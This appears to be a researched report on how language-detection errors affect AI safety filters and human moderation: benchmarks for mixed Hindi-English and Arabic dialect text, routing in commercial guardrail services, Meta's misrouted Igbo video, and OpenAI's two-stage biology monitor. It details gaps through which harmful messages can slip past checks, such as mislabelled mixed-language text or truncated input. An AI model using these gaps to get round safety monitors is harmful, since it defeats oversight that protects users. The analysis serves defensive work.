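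They improved it by varying the spellings in the training text. For each word, their program chose at random from the eight most likely spellings, so the Hindi word for "last" might appear as *pichhale* in one sentence and *pichle* in another. Recall rose to 86% for Hindi and 65% for Urdu. On the full test of 20 languages, a version that also used some real web text reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier system. The new detector was a simple fastText model, while the earlier one was a neural network that required more computation.

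That is a large gain, but it does not show how the detector would label the student's message. All 20 labels are South Asian languages, so the detector could not have returned "English". The test sentences also came from Wikipedia and contained none of the switching between Hindi and English that is normal in Hinglish.

Arabic dialects are harder still, because people disagree about the boundaries between them. When annotators gave a CommonLID line two different labels, about 60% of the time both labels were kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written variety) and Egyptian. Some answers that a test counts as errors may therefore be reasonable.

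*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) used the language detector GlotLID to check whether language models could write in a requested dialect. A separate judge accepted 47% to 56% of the text meant to be Algerian, depending on the model, but GlotLID labelled less than 2% as Algerian. It also often labelled clearly colloquial Gulf Arabic as Najdi, a neighbouring variety from central Saudi Arabia. Because models wrote the text, some of it may have been poor Algerian, and the judge may have accepted too much. The gap is still wide enough to make GlotLID a weak basis for deciding which Arabic reviewer should get a text.

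Language models and speech detectors also misidentify Arabic dialects. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), many language models did worse than random guessing at identifying a question's dialect. CAMeL Tools, a dedicated dialect tool, did best on average. *ADI-20* (2025) found that speech detectors often mistook Jordanian Arabic for Lebanese, Palestinian or Syrian.

One response to frequent confusion between dialects is to merge their labels, as Fedorova and colleagues did for eight Arabic dialects in OpenLID-v3. Confusing those dialects then no longer counts as an error, and merging them may do no harm if one filter handles all Arabic well. But it also leaves a platform unable to match posts to reviewers by dialect. *DialectalArabicMMLU* warns against treating standard and dialectal Arabic as one language, because a model that scored highly on standard Arabic did extremely badly at recognising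 some dialects.

### When the label covers only one of two languages

CommonLID cannot measure this error, because its annotators labelled mixed lines with the dominant language. A detector that labelled the student's message "English" might be scored as fully correct. *DIVERS-Bench* tests for the error separately, using real mixed sentences in ten language pairs. Ojo and colleagues took each detector's two highest-scoring languages and counted a full match if both were right.

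In most tests, the detectors found both languages in close to 0% of sentences. The best result was 16.0%, for OpenLID on sentences that mix Basque and Spanish. On 7,440 Hindi-English sentences, ConLID did best with 0.44% (about 33 sentences), while GlotLID and OpenLID found both languages in none. The detectors more often found only one of the two languages, with a strong bias towards dominant languages such as English. This bias is a problem in the student's case because the English words are the harmless ones.

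The near-zero figures depend partly on the test. When Radoła and colleagues used the same method to make GlotLID return two languages, it got both right in 20% of mixed sentences, averaged over eight language pairs. They had left out very short sentences and used some different sources. This would still be a poor fix, because a detector that always returns two languages is wrong on every sentence with only one.

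Burchell and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They compared three detectors fast enough for large collections of text: OpenLID with a minimum score, MultiLID, and Franc, which compares counts of three-letter sequences. They judged none adequate, because each either missed the second language too often or added languages that were not there. MaskLID, released later that year, did far better on mixed sentences.

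The largest recent gain is the rise from 30% to 54% in exact matches on mixed sentences that Radoła and colleagues reported in September 2026. Besides a new detector with better word scores, their system uses integer linear programming, a way of finding the best combination of whole-number choices under fixed rules. Here every choice is a yes or a no: does word $t$ belong to language $l$? If $y_{l,t}$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $c_{l,t}$ is the detector's score for that word and language, the program looks for the choices that maximise

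$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l}\sum_{t} c_{l,t}\,y_{l,t} \;-\; P \times n$$

$T$ is the number of words, $n$ is the number of languages used, and each word can belong to at most one language. The full version also gives the second language's words slightly less weight. The penalty $P$ stops the program from adding a language just because one word looks Dutch. MaskLID picks one language before looking for the next, so an early mistake can remove evidence for the second. The new method evaluates the whole sentence at once.

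The table shows the share of mixed-language sentences for which each system identified exactly the right languages. The middle column isolates the effect of the new detector.

| Language pair | MaskLID with GlotLID | MaskLID with the new detector | Integer programming with the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-German | 61% | 68% | 81% |
| Turkish-English | 34% | 36% | 78% |
| Basque-Spanish | 59% | 55% | 73% |
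| Indonesian-English | 38% | 47% | 52% |
| Nepali-English | 3% | 16% | 38% |
| Wolof-French | 16% | 35% | 37% |
| Spanish-English | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Hindi-English | 10% | 17% | 34% |

The Hindi-English score improved more than threefold but is still the lowest, with two out of three sentences labeled with the wrong set of languages. These sentences came from social media, and the less-used language in each averaged only about 13 characters. The student's message is easier in this respect because it contains a full clause of Hindi. A single Hindi word in an English sentence would be harder, and Radoła and colleagues expect their method to fail on very short insertions.

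Settings that improve results on mixed text do worse on text in one language. Plain GlotLID labeled 97% of single-language sentences correctly, but it returns only one label, so it could never get a mixed sentence fully right. The balanced setting in the table got 88% of single-language sentences right. With no penalty for extra languages, the system got 67% of mixed sentences right but only 4% of single-language ones, because it nearly always found a second language. It often labeled English-only sentences as both English and Dutch.

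For a safety check, a missing "Hindi" label is worse than an extra "Dutch" label, because it could lose the only warning in the message, while the extra label might trigger an unnecessary second check. Exact-match scores count each as one error, so recall, which ignores extra labels, is more useful here. In mixed sentences, the balanced setting found 76% of the languages present, and the setting with no penalty found 82%. For Hindi-English, the balanced setting found 65%.

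Reported figures are much higher for detectors that label each word, but an overall figure can hide weak results on one of the languages. *EnTaCs* (Bontempo, 2026) trained such a detector for YouTube comments that mix English with Tamil in Latin letters. It labelled 93.3% of test words correctly, but F1 was 93.2 for English and 63.8 for Tamil. These figures are uncertain because the only annotator was not proficient in Tamil.

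The 93.3% figure probably does not apply to the comments themselves. The detector made so few errors overall, and scored so low on Tamil, that Tamil words can have made up no more than about 13% of the test. In the comments Bontempo later analysed, the detector labelled about 63% of the words as Tamil.

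## What does a wrong language label do to a chatbot's safety filter?

A wrong language label does the most damage when a product uses the label to choose which safety filter runs or what text the filter receives. It does much less damage if the label only sets the language of the chatbot's reply. Products differ widely in how they use the label, so the same detector error rate can be dangerous in one product and nearly harmless in another.

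Almost nobody has published a count of the harmful messages that a filter missed because of a wrong language label, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how each product uses the label.

### When the label decides whether to translate

Developers have plenty of labelled English text for training a safety filter but very little in most other languages, so they often translate each message into English and run an English filter on the result. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta's research lab FAIR, tested this on toxic and hateful posts in 17 languages. The researchers scored each approach by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

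They compared the best combination of translator and English filter with the best filter for the original language, leaving out filters trained on the same collection of posts. Translation won in 13 of the 16 languages where this comparison was possible. These are six of the results:

| Language | Filter on the original text | Translation, then an English filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
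| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The count of 13 wins slightly overstates translation's advantage, because four of them come from languages in which both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. There were six such languages, including Hindi. Five of the six share one dataset of Indian-language comments, so a problem with that data may partly explain the low scores. Translation won in nine of the other ten languages, often by a wide margin.

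The exception was Levantine Arabic, where a filter working on the original dialect did slightly better. This is weak evidence because it is only one result, but it is consistent with other work. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation errors and shifts in meaning are a particular problem with dialectal and mixed-language text. Translation can also hide a toxic phrase or introduce one.

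The FAIR researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model with safety training, refused to translate some toxic posts. If a filter received the refusal instead of a translation, it could easily pass the post as harmless, because a polite refusal contains nothing toxic. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated all the previously refused posts that human annotators checked.

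These results don't include routing errors, because the researchers matched each translator and filter to the known language of the dataset. A real product has to rely on a language detector. In *X-Guard*, a wrong "English" label would send the student's message to the evaluator untranslated. The evaluator learned its safety task in English, but its underlying language model may have learned some romanised Hindi from the web, so it may still flag the message.

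The opposite error, labelling English as another language, is probably milder. An English tweet such as "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", which langid.py labelled Danish, would go to the translator unnecessarily, and the translator might return it unchanged or garble it. A wrong label could also spoil the translation of text that does need translating, because mBART-50, the translation model that X-Guard's developers adapted, normally takes a code for the source language along with the text.

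*X-Guard* reports 97.20% accuracy in English and 70.38% over 132 languages. Recall on unsafe text fell from 0.96 to 0.65, so the system missed about 35 of every 100 unsafe messages instead of four. The developers traced low scores to failed translations, but these figures do not separate errors in detection, translation and evaluation. The evaluator receives untranslated text both when a detector wrongly returns "English" and when a translator leaves the text unchanged.

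A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let $d$ be the share of messages with the right label, $a$ the accuracy after a right label and $b$ the accuracy after a wrong one:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = d\,a + (1-d)\,b$$

Suppose the evaluator does no better than a coin toss after a wrong label, so $b = 0.5$. An overall accuracy of 70.38% could then come from a perfect detector, followed by translation and evaluation that are right 70% of the time, or from a detector that is right 60% of the time, followed by translation and evaluation that are right 84% of the time when the label is correct. Better translation would be the priority in the first case and better detection in the second. To tell them apart, someone would have to run the same messages with the detector's labels and again with the correct ones.

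### When two labels disagree

A language label can stop a commercial safety check from running. Model Armor, a Google service that screens prompts and responses for harmful content and attacks, lets developers state the language of a message or have the service detect it. Until 27 February 2026, Model Armor compared the stated language with the detected one and skipped the request if they differed, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

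This rule would have been especially likely to affect mixed-language messages. Suppose an Indian company stated "Hindi" for every user who had chosen Hindi at sign-up. If the detector returned "English" for the student's message, Model Armor would have skipped it, even though the message contained both languages. The company's own code might then have held the message or passed it to the chatbot unchecked.

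When a request states its language, Model Armor now uses that language and does not run its own detection, according to Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata*. This prevents the skipped requests, but nothing catches a wrongly stated language. Many developers would probably take the language from the phone's settings, which are a poor guide for people who write Hinglish. Google Cloud refers to a translation process for non-English requests, so a message wrongly declared English would presumably not be translated, much as in X-Guard.

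Location can restrict the filter too, even when every label is right. Some companies need to keep all processing inside one country. Google Cloud's *feature availability by region* says that in the regions reserved for this, the detectors for harmful content and for attacks support only English, and developers cannot turn on multi-language detection. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists India and Singapore among these regions. A company that kept its data in India for privacy reasons could therefore end up checking the student's message with an English-only filter.

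Filter coverage is uneven across languages, even with full support. A June 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* lists nine languages in which Google had tested the filters, not including Hindi or Arabic. Google says the filters can work in other languages, but the quality may vary.

### When the label chooses the filter

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has two tiers, and a customer who uses both may need a language label to choose between them. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish, and the Standard tier supports dozens more languages. AWS leaves the choice to the customer, but suggests Classic for applications that mainly handle those three languages or for companies that need more time to migrate. It recommends moving to Standard in phases.

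A company in the middle of that move could easily keep its old Classic guardrail for English, French and Spanish and send everything else to a new Standard one. Many label errors would then be harmless. Spanish text labelled French would still go to Classic, which supports both languages, and Tamil labelled Telugu would still go to Standard. English labelled Hindi would go to Standard instead of Classic, but Standard also supports English.

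Labelling Hindi as English is the dangerous error, because the text then goes to a tier with no listed support for Hindi, where AWS's "ineffective" warning applies. A detector that is right 98% of the time could be worse for this company than one that is right 90% of the time, if most of the first detector's errors were Hinglish labelled as English and most of the second's were confusions between Tamil and Telugu.

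Even a correct label may not be precise enough, because language support differs between the checks inside a single guardrail. The table shows some of the combinations AWS lists. Content filters screen for material such as hate or violence, and word filters block particular words.

| Language of the message | Classic tier content filters | Standard tier content filters | Standard tier denied topics | Word filters |
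|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Hindi | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Russian in Latin letters | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Amharic | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

If a detector labels romanised Hindi only as "Hindi", the customer's program would find Hindi among the best-supported languages and treat the message as covered. Support can also differ by check. The Standard tier lists Amharic as supported for catching subjects the customer has banned, but not for catching violent threats. A router would therefore need to record the script as well as the language, and look up support for each check separately.

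A company with strict rules about where its data goes might also stay with the older Classic tier and go without Standard's wider language support, a trade-off similar to the one with Model Armor. Standard uses cross-Region inference, which means that AWS can process a request in a different region from the one that received it.

### When the label only chooses the refusal

The language detector has a much smaller role in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to chatbots. When a check blocks a message, the library can use the detector to refuse in the user's language. It has prepared refusals in nine languages, including Hindi and Arabic, and uses English for all others, according to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the feature under version 0.20.0 and name the detector as fast-langdetect, a small package that runs a fastText model.

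Pouyanpi (2025), the developer who proposed the feature on GitHub, designed it to run the safety check first and detect the language only after a block. In NVIDIA's example set-up, a single guard model covering the same nine languages judges the message before any label is assigned, so a wrong label does not change the verdict. Missing the danger in the student's message would be a filter error.

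The label could still matter if the refusal differs by language. The default English refusal is "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", which is a poor reply to someone in distress in any language. Developers can write their own refusal for each language, and one might include an Indian crisis line only in the Hindi version. The student, labelled "English", would then get a refusal without the number.

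In NVIDIA's tests, the detector correctly identified the language of 99.71% of 40,500 texts in nine languages, and 99.35% of 336,283 texts from a safety dataset in eight of them. The second test still produced about 2,200 errors. Pouyanpi found that most errors involved single words, similar languages such as Hindi and Marathi, or English inside text in another language. The student's message belongs to the last group, so an average above 99% is little assurance that the detector will label it correctly.

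By default, the package also cuts each text to its first 80 characters before detection. Its documentation, which Socket reproduces, gives "stable results" as the reason. The median text was 97 characters long in one test dataset and 111 in the other, so the detector used only the opening of more than half the texts in each. This probably reduced accuracy only slightly, since each text had a single language label and the opening was usually enough to identify it.

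The cut matters more for a message that switches language partway through. The student's message is 82 characters, so it would lose only the last two. But the student might have written: "Sorry to bother you again, I had a really long day at college and my head hurts. Ab jeene ka mann nahi karta." The English part is exactly 80 characters, so the detector would receive no Hindi, and even a perfect detector would return "English".

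In NeMo Guardrails, the result would be a refusal in English, because the cut shortens only the detector's copy of the text and the guard model still receives the full text. In a translate-first design that used this package with its default setting, the same cut would keep the message from reaching the translator. A related problem affects programs that join the developer's instructions, the user's question and retrieved documents into one long prompt. If the detector receives the combined prompt, the first 80 characters may contain only the developer's instructions.

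Another developer reviewing the proposal raised such prompts and asked for an adjustable limit. Pouyanpi thought that most users would keep the defaults. The reviewer also asked what would happen if other checks needed language detection later, and Pouyanpi suggested moving the detector to where every check could use it. That is sensible software design, but the detector was chosen for wording refusals, and sharing it would make it easy for someone to use it to decide which safety check runs. Developers would need to reconsider the 80-character limit before using the detector that way.

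### When speech recognition depends on the label

A voice assistant must transcribe speech before a text filter can check it, and a language label can affect the transcription. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes Polaris, Hippocratic AI's system for talking to patients by phone. When Polaris detects a change of language, it switches its speech recogniser, synthetic voice and language model together.

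A common speech recognition error turns the Spanish "sí" ("yes") into the English letter "C". If the system asks a patient whether the chest pain has come back and the patient says "sí", a recogniser set to English might transcribe only "C". Polaris has more than thirty supervisor models, which check for problems such as overdoses and decide when a person should take over the call. Adding more would not help if they all received the same wrong letter. With typed text, a later filter can still check the student's original words, but here only the audio contains the "yes".

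Code-switching makes this harder, because callers often move between English and Spanish or Arabic when they mention numbers, medicines or insurance terms. Mukherjee and colleagues report that conventional speech recognisers often treat the switch as noise, which leads to wrong details in the transcript and "mismatched safety prompts". Multilingual recognisers can also blend languages, replacing a word with a rough equivalent from the other language without marking the change.

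Polaris therefore checks the language throughout the call, and maintains safety information in English, Spanish and Arabic in parallel so that a medicine or dose is not lost when the caller switches. In one call about heatwave safety, the system opened in English, but the patient answered only in Spanish, saying that they spoke no English, so Polaris finished the call in Spanish. Even with the right language label, general-purpose Arabic recognisers often have word error rates above 30% on medicine names, so Polaris has several recognisers vote on each name.

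The heatwave call is a single success, described by the company that built the system. The company's overall clinical safety score of 99.9% combines every kind of error, so it doesn't measure how often a wrong language label put a patient at risk. In a smaller audit, human experts rechecked the forms that Polaris had filled in from a random 2.5% of calls. Among the calls with at least one mistake in the form, Mukherjee and colleagues attributed 60% to speech recognition or to faults in how the application was set up and coordinated, and 40% to the form-filling model. They did not count how many of the speech recognition errors began with the wrong language.

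## What is known about misrouted posts on social platforms?

In at least one documented case, a wrong language label sent a harmful Facebook video from Nigeria to the wrong reviewers. The video stayed up for about five months. Reviews and interviews suggest that misrouting happens more widely, but no platform has published a count. Most of this evidence can't show whether a wrong decision came from misrouting, understaffing or a weak classifier.

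Large platforms often use a post's language label to choose both the filter that checks it and the person who reviews it. A mislabeled post can go to a reviewer who doesn't know the language and may have to rely on the pictures, a machine translation or the number of complaints.

### An Igbo video with an English caption

In December 2023, a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two frightened, bleeding men. Bystanders questioned them in Igbo, a language with tens of millions of speakers. One man gave his name and said that people had beaten him for having sex with another man. The user added a mocking caption in English. Nigeria criminalises same-sex relationships, so identifying the men put them at further risk.

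*Homophobic Violence in West Africa*, an October 2024 decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, describes how Meta misrouted a video in which all the speech was in Igbo. Meta's software labelled the post English because the caption was in English, and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. By February 2024, 92 users had reported the post 112 times. Two reviewers found no violation, and a third agreed with them on appeal. People viewed the video more than 3.6 million times before Meta removed it in May 2024, after the Board had raised the case. Even then, Meta first told the Board that the language was Swahili.

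Meta has a few Igbo speakers who handle escalated cases, but none who do routine review. Posts in languages without routine reviewers are supposed to go to "language-agnostic" reviewers, who work from machine translations. The video should have gone to these reviewers but did not, so this was a routing error.

It is less certain that the routing error kept the video up. The English caption said that the men had been caught having sex and called this "funny", and their injuries were visible. The Board found that the caption itself broke Meta's rules on bullying and hate speech. Meta's investigation suggested that the reviewers had considered only one rule, which applies when the person shown in a post is the one who reports it. An English speaker who checked every rule could have removed the video without understanding any Igbo. A translation would have added the man's name and his forced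 confession, but neither Meta nor the Board describes testing whether a language-agnostic reviewer would have decided differently.

The Board recommended that Meta send every post containing an unsupported language to language-agnostic review, even if the post also contains a supported one. It also wanted reviewers to be able to redirect such posts themselves. Meta accepted this in part in its reply, *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* (2024). It said reviewers could already redirect posts, and that with a mixed-language post they assess the part they understand and pass the rest on with notes. But this depends on reviewers noticing that they have missed something, and all three reviewers of the Igbo video had reached a verdict on it.

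Meta also argued that reviewers from the right region often do better than language-agnostic ones, even when they don't speak the language, because they know the local context. It gave no figures to support this. The two approaches can be combined, since a Nigerian reviewer could also use a translation, and Meta said it was working towards language-agnostic review with regional expertise.

Other Board cases involving language had different causes. In 2021, Facebook removed a Burmese post that criticised China. According to Engadget's *Facebook's Oversight Board orders a post criticizing the Myanmar coup*, a translation led four reviewers to think the writer was attacking Chinese people. Burmese uses the same word for a state and its people. The upstream error was in the translation rather than the choice of reviewer.

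In a Kenyan case, Meta removed a political comment because it contained "tugeges", a word on Meta's slur list. The Oversight Board decided that the word should not have been classed as a slur at the time. A reviewer fluent in the language could have made the same mistake by following the list. After Meta wrongly removed a post by an Urdu newspaper in India, the Board asked for more review capacity in all languages for the system that looks for mistaken removals. That recommendation concerns staffing, which better language detection would not fix.

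### Arabic posts in May 2021

The best-known evidence about dialect comes from an independent review of Meta's content moderation during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Civil society groups had complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about antisemitic content, and the Oversight Board called for the review. Meta commissioned it from the consultancy BSR, which interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined individual cases and studied Meta's internal data. BSR published its findings in September 2022.

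BSR found errors in both directions. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, while it had more often failed to act on violating Hebrew content. BSR gave two "possible root causes" for the wrongful removals and said that Meta should investigate them further:

- Arabic classifiers "may have higher error rates for Palestinian Arabic".
- Arabic posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood the dialect.

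The first would be a filter error and the second a routing error. BSR did not establish that either error caused the removals, and it did not estimate how many posts went to unsuitable reviewers.

Elsewhere in the review, BSR made a firmer claim about the classifiers, calling them "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic. Its reasons were that the dialect is less common than others and that the classifiers learn from human reviewers' decisions, including the mistakes of reviewers who lack the right language or cultural knowledge.

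So a routing error could later cause a filter error. Suppose a Moroccan reviewer misunderstands a harmless Palestinian idiom and removes the post. The decision becomes a training example, and the classifier learns to flag the idiom. Sending later posts to Palestinian reviewers would not correct the classifier until their decisions outweighed the old ones in its training data.

BSR also warned that nobody had measured how common violating posts were in Israel and Palestine, so there was no "ground truth" for how many Meta should have removed. It considered Meta's figures too unreliable to publish in detail.

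Suppose, for example, that 10% of removals are mistakes in both Arabic and Hebrew, and that Meta removes 200 posts per thousand Arabic speakers and 50 per thousand Hebrew speakers. It would then wrongly remove 20 posts per thousand Arabic speakers and five per thousand Hebrew speakers. Arabic speakers would suffer four times as many mistakes per person, even though reviewers were equally accurate in both languages. The difference would still be harmful, but it would not be evidence of misrouting.

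A wrongful removal could also make a user's later posts less visible, through the "strikes" Meta gave accounts for violations. The strikes stayed in place if the user did not appeal. BSR considered this especially serious for activists and journalists during a crisis.

BSR described several other problems that dialect routing would not have solved, or would have solved only in part:

| Problem | Effect | Would dialect routing have helped? |
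|---|---|---|
| On peak days, staff had up to ten times as many cases, with too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers. | Meta struggled to enforce its rules well. | Only if suitable reviewers had time for the extra posts. |
| Meta banned praise of listed organisations, even for their work in government. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was on the list. | Palestinians could not share some kinds of political content that others could. | No. A reviewer who applied the rule correctly would still remove the post. |
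| An outsourced worker added #AlAqsa to a block list, confusing a mosque with an armed group. | Search results hid the hashtag. | No. The block did not depend on a reviewer's reading of each post. |

### A missing Hebrew classifier

The label "Hebrew" was usually precise enough for human review. BSR noted that Hebrew is more standardised than Arabic and that most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer was likely to know both the language and the local context, which could not be assumed of an Arabic reviewer.

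For automated detection, however, Meta had an Arabic classifier for hostile speech but no working Hebrew one, so even a perfect language detector could not have routed Hebrew posts correctly. The solution to this coverage gap was to build a Hebrew classifier. BSR attributed the weaker enforcement in Hebrew largely to the gap and to the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

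By September 2022, Meta had launched a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier, according to *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* by Miranda Sissons, then the company's director of human rights. She wrote that Meta expected the classifier to significantly improve its handling of surges of violating posts, but she gave no accuracy figures. Two years later, the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 and 11 other groups were still asking Meta to publish the classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. In their letter, reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), they argued that harmful Hebrew content had spread widely since 7 October 2023.

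### Meta's dialect routing

BSR's ninth recommendation was that Meta "continue establishing mechanisms" to route Arabic posts by dialect or region. Its tenth was to assess whether a classifier for specific Arabic dialects was feasible and desirable. The ninth addresses posts sent to unsuitable reviewers, and the tenth addresses classifier mistakes about which posts need attention.

At first, Meta agreed only to study whether dialect routing was feasible. Sissons wrote that the company was considering hiring reviewers who knew more dialects and training its software to tell dialects apart. Meta would need to do both, because a dialect label is of little use without a reviewer who knows that dialect.

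Meta launched a dialect-routing system in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's review. Meta (2025), the company's final update on the recommendations, describes a system that detects the dialect of Arabic content and sends it to the moderators most likely to understand that dialect. The system is also designed to adjust to changes in demand. Meta had concluded that such routing would make moderation of "high severity content" more precise.

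In its December 2025 update, Meta marked the recommendation "complete", its term for having done what it committed to do. Meta said it expected more accurate enforcement and fewer errors. It did not publish error rates from before or after the launch, or say how often the system identified the dialect correctly.

The missing figures matter because other detectors often confuse Arabic dialects. Meta's system may be much better. Sending a Palestinian post to a Jordanian reviewer, who may understand it well enough, would also be a less serious error than sending it to a Moroccan reviewer. During a surge like the one in May 2021, Meta would also have to choose between waiting for the best reviewer and using whoever was free, and it has not explained how its system balances the two.

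In a letter dated 30 October 2024, ARTICLE 19 and the other groups called Meta's work on dialect routing "still incomplete". The system launched in November, so the letter does not assess the launched version. The groups also complained about missing evidence and asked for accuracy figures on the changes Meta was making. The final update a year later included none for dialect routing.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it had launched the first version of a new system for measuring how precise its enforcement is and how well its reviewers perform. The Oversight Board's request that Meta publish hate-speech accuracy results comparable across languages or regions was still "in progress".

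The same report describes an audit of the training data for Meta's video classifiers on dangerous organisations. The Board had requested the audit after a case about a video from Sudan, to find out whether the data covered enough languages, dialects, regions and conflicts. Meta said the data included a wide range of countries and types of violation, and that it had worked on underrepresented areas. It promised to share more with the Board confidentially. Data from many countries may still miss some of their dialects, so outsiders can't tell whether the audit settled the question of dialect coverage.

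Meta's moderation has also changed since most of these events, so the error patterns of 2021 may not match those of the current systems. The company described a general shift from automated detection towards user reports, which would make it more important to assign reported posts to the right people. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta said it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement.

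### Moderators outside their own language

Research on other platforms and regions suggests that many posts reach unsuitable reviewers because of hiring and assignment policies, even when the language label is right. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. The 18-month project for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, included interviews with moderators, company representatives and users, and a survey of 562 frequent social media users.

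Moderators often had to review posts in dialects other than their own; a Tunisian might receive posts from the Gulf. Kenyans handled most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania, because outsourcing companies mainly hired locally to avoid visa problems. Some companies expected a few Quechua speakers to cover varieties that differ greatly from one another. Tamil moderators sometimes received English machine translations without knowing what the original language was.

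A detector that labels a Gulf post "Arabic" is correct, and the system sends the post to an Arabic speaker as intended. A more precise label could send the post to a Gulf reviewer if the company employs any, but it can't help if all the reviewers are Tunisian. The Kiswahili case looks more like a hiring problem, since there were few Tanzanian moderators to receive the posts.

Workload makes these errors harder to correct. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, that allows about 29 to 41 seconds per item. Meta says its reviewers write notes and pass these posts on, but a moderator with so little time could easily miss a second language or decide to skip those steps.

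On TikTok, location could affect which rules applied to a post as well as who reviewed it. Moderators said TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but required moderators to remove similar videos from Tanzania. A wrong location label could therefore lead a reviewer to apply the wrong policy. Moderators also said they often forgot which interpretation belonged to which region, so they could apply the wrong rule even when the label was right.

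In the survey, about 58% of Tamil respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22% of Kiswahili respondents. The survey can't show how common any of these errors are, because some of those decisions may have been correct and users rarely know who or what reviewed their posts.

*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) provides more direct evidence about language detectors. It draws on interviews with 22 people who study or build moderation and language tools for the same four languages. One industry practitioner said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. The company had tried to match content with suitable moderators but often failed because language identification was poor.

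This account supports BSR's suspicion that posts go to reviewers who don't know the dialect, and it identifies the detector as a cause. But it is one person's description of an unnamed company, with no error rate. The moderators were also labelling training data, so their mistakes could end up in a classifier. The two studies share an author and cover the same languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research teams would be.

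Shahid and colleagues' other interviewees described familiar detection errors. Tools for collecting posts often labelled mixed-language text, or text in Latin letters, as English. Detectors confused Tamil-English posts with Kannada-English and Telugu-English ones. These errors made it harder to collect and label training data, but the interviewees did not link them to particular moderation decisions. One interviewee recalled a company with only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. Better routing could not have solved that problem, because two people could not know enough about every Arab country.

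According to Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who reviewed videos at TikTok's hub in Kenya, received videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and many other languages he did not know. He usually left a video up if the pictures looked harmless and nobody had reported it, but he took it down if many people had reported it.

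That rule would probably have removed the Igbo video, which had 112 reports. It would also let an organised group remove a harmless video by reporting it repeatedly, a tactic that Elswah and colleagues found among Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili users. And it would leave up a threat spoken over ordinary pictures until enough people reported it.

Chamisa, who discloses that he builds moderation technology, retells Tsegay's story from a March 2026 report in the *Christian Science Monitor*. It is unclear from the account why Tsegay received those videos. A detector may have mislabelled them, TikTok may have had no suitable reviewer, or the system may have sent them to whoever was available. TikTok told the newspaper that it combines technology with human moderation in many languages, but declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover.

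## What can a topic classifier let through before the closer check?

A topic classifier can let through any dangerous message that it does not flag as being about a sensitive subject, because the closer check then never runs. When OpenAI introduced its biology classifier, the target was to catch at least 95% of biology content, so the classifier could miss one biology message in twenty and still meet it. OpenAI has not published how many of the missed messages are dangerous.

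### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI first described the monitor in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can also browse the web and run code. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it took precautions as though the agent could. All of the agent's traffic goes through the topic classifier, which sends only content about biology to the reasoning model. The reasoning model assigns that content to a category in a list of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see the response. The list separates general science from laboratory help that could serve either medicine or a weapon, and from work that has hardly any legitimate use.

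The topic classifier has an easier task than the closer check because it doesn't have to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Its false alarms also do little harm, since a cooking message it mistakes for biology gets a second check rather than a refusal.

OpenAI published these figures for the two stages:

| Stage | What it separates | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
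| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | 0.960 | 0.737 | Content resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biology from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts |

The first row depends on the cut-off OpenAI chose for the classifier's scores, at which recall was at least 0.95. A lower cut-off would catch more biology but send the reasoning model more unrelated content. With the published figures, the classifier would pass on 960 of every 1,000 biology messages, along with about 340 messages on other subjects. The other 40 biology messages would not reach the reasoning model.

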